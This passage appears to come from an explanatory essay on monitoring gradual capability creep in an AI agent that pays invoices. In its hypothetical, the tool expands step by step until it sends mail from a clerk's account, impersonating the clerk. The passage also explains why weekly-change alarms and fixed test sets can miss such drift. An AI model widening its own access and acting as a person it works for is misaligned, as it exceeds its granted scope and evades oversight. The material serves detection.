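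The hardest error to notice is overlooking a slow series of small gains in what an agent can do. Suppose Version A's tool begins by reading order records. A month later it can read staff email to find missing order numbers. Then it can draft questions to suppliers, then send them, and finally send them from the clerk's account because suppliers reply faster. Each change gets a few more invoices paid and looks minor beside the one before. The error becomes visible only when someone compares the latest version of the tool with the first and sees that a tool for looking up numbers can now impersonate the clerk.

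The same thing can happen to the clerk's error rate. If it rises by one percentage point a week, it takes 30 weeks to go from 10% to 40%. An alarm triggered by a five-point rise since the previous week will never go off, but one triggered by a five-point rise since the start will go off in week five.

Chen and colleagues propose testing the agent itself on a fixed set of situations and comparing its decisions at each stage with those of the original version. This measures how much the agent has changed, not whether it has become better or worse, so someone still has to read the decisions that differ. They also propose measuring how much an agent keeps of its past failures, refusals and corrections, or consults when it chooses an update. An agent that remembers only successes would record that a deadline sped up the clerk but forget that a flawed invoice got through.

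Fixed tests reveal changes only in the situations they cover. If every test concerns order numbers, none will show that the agent has become willing to use the clerk's account.
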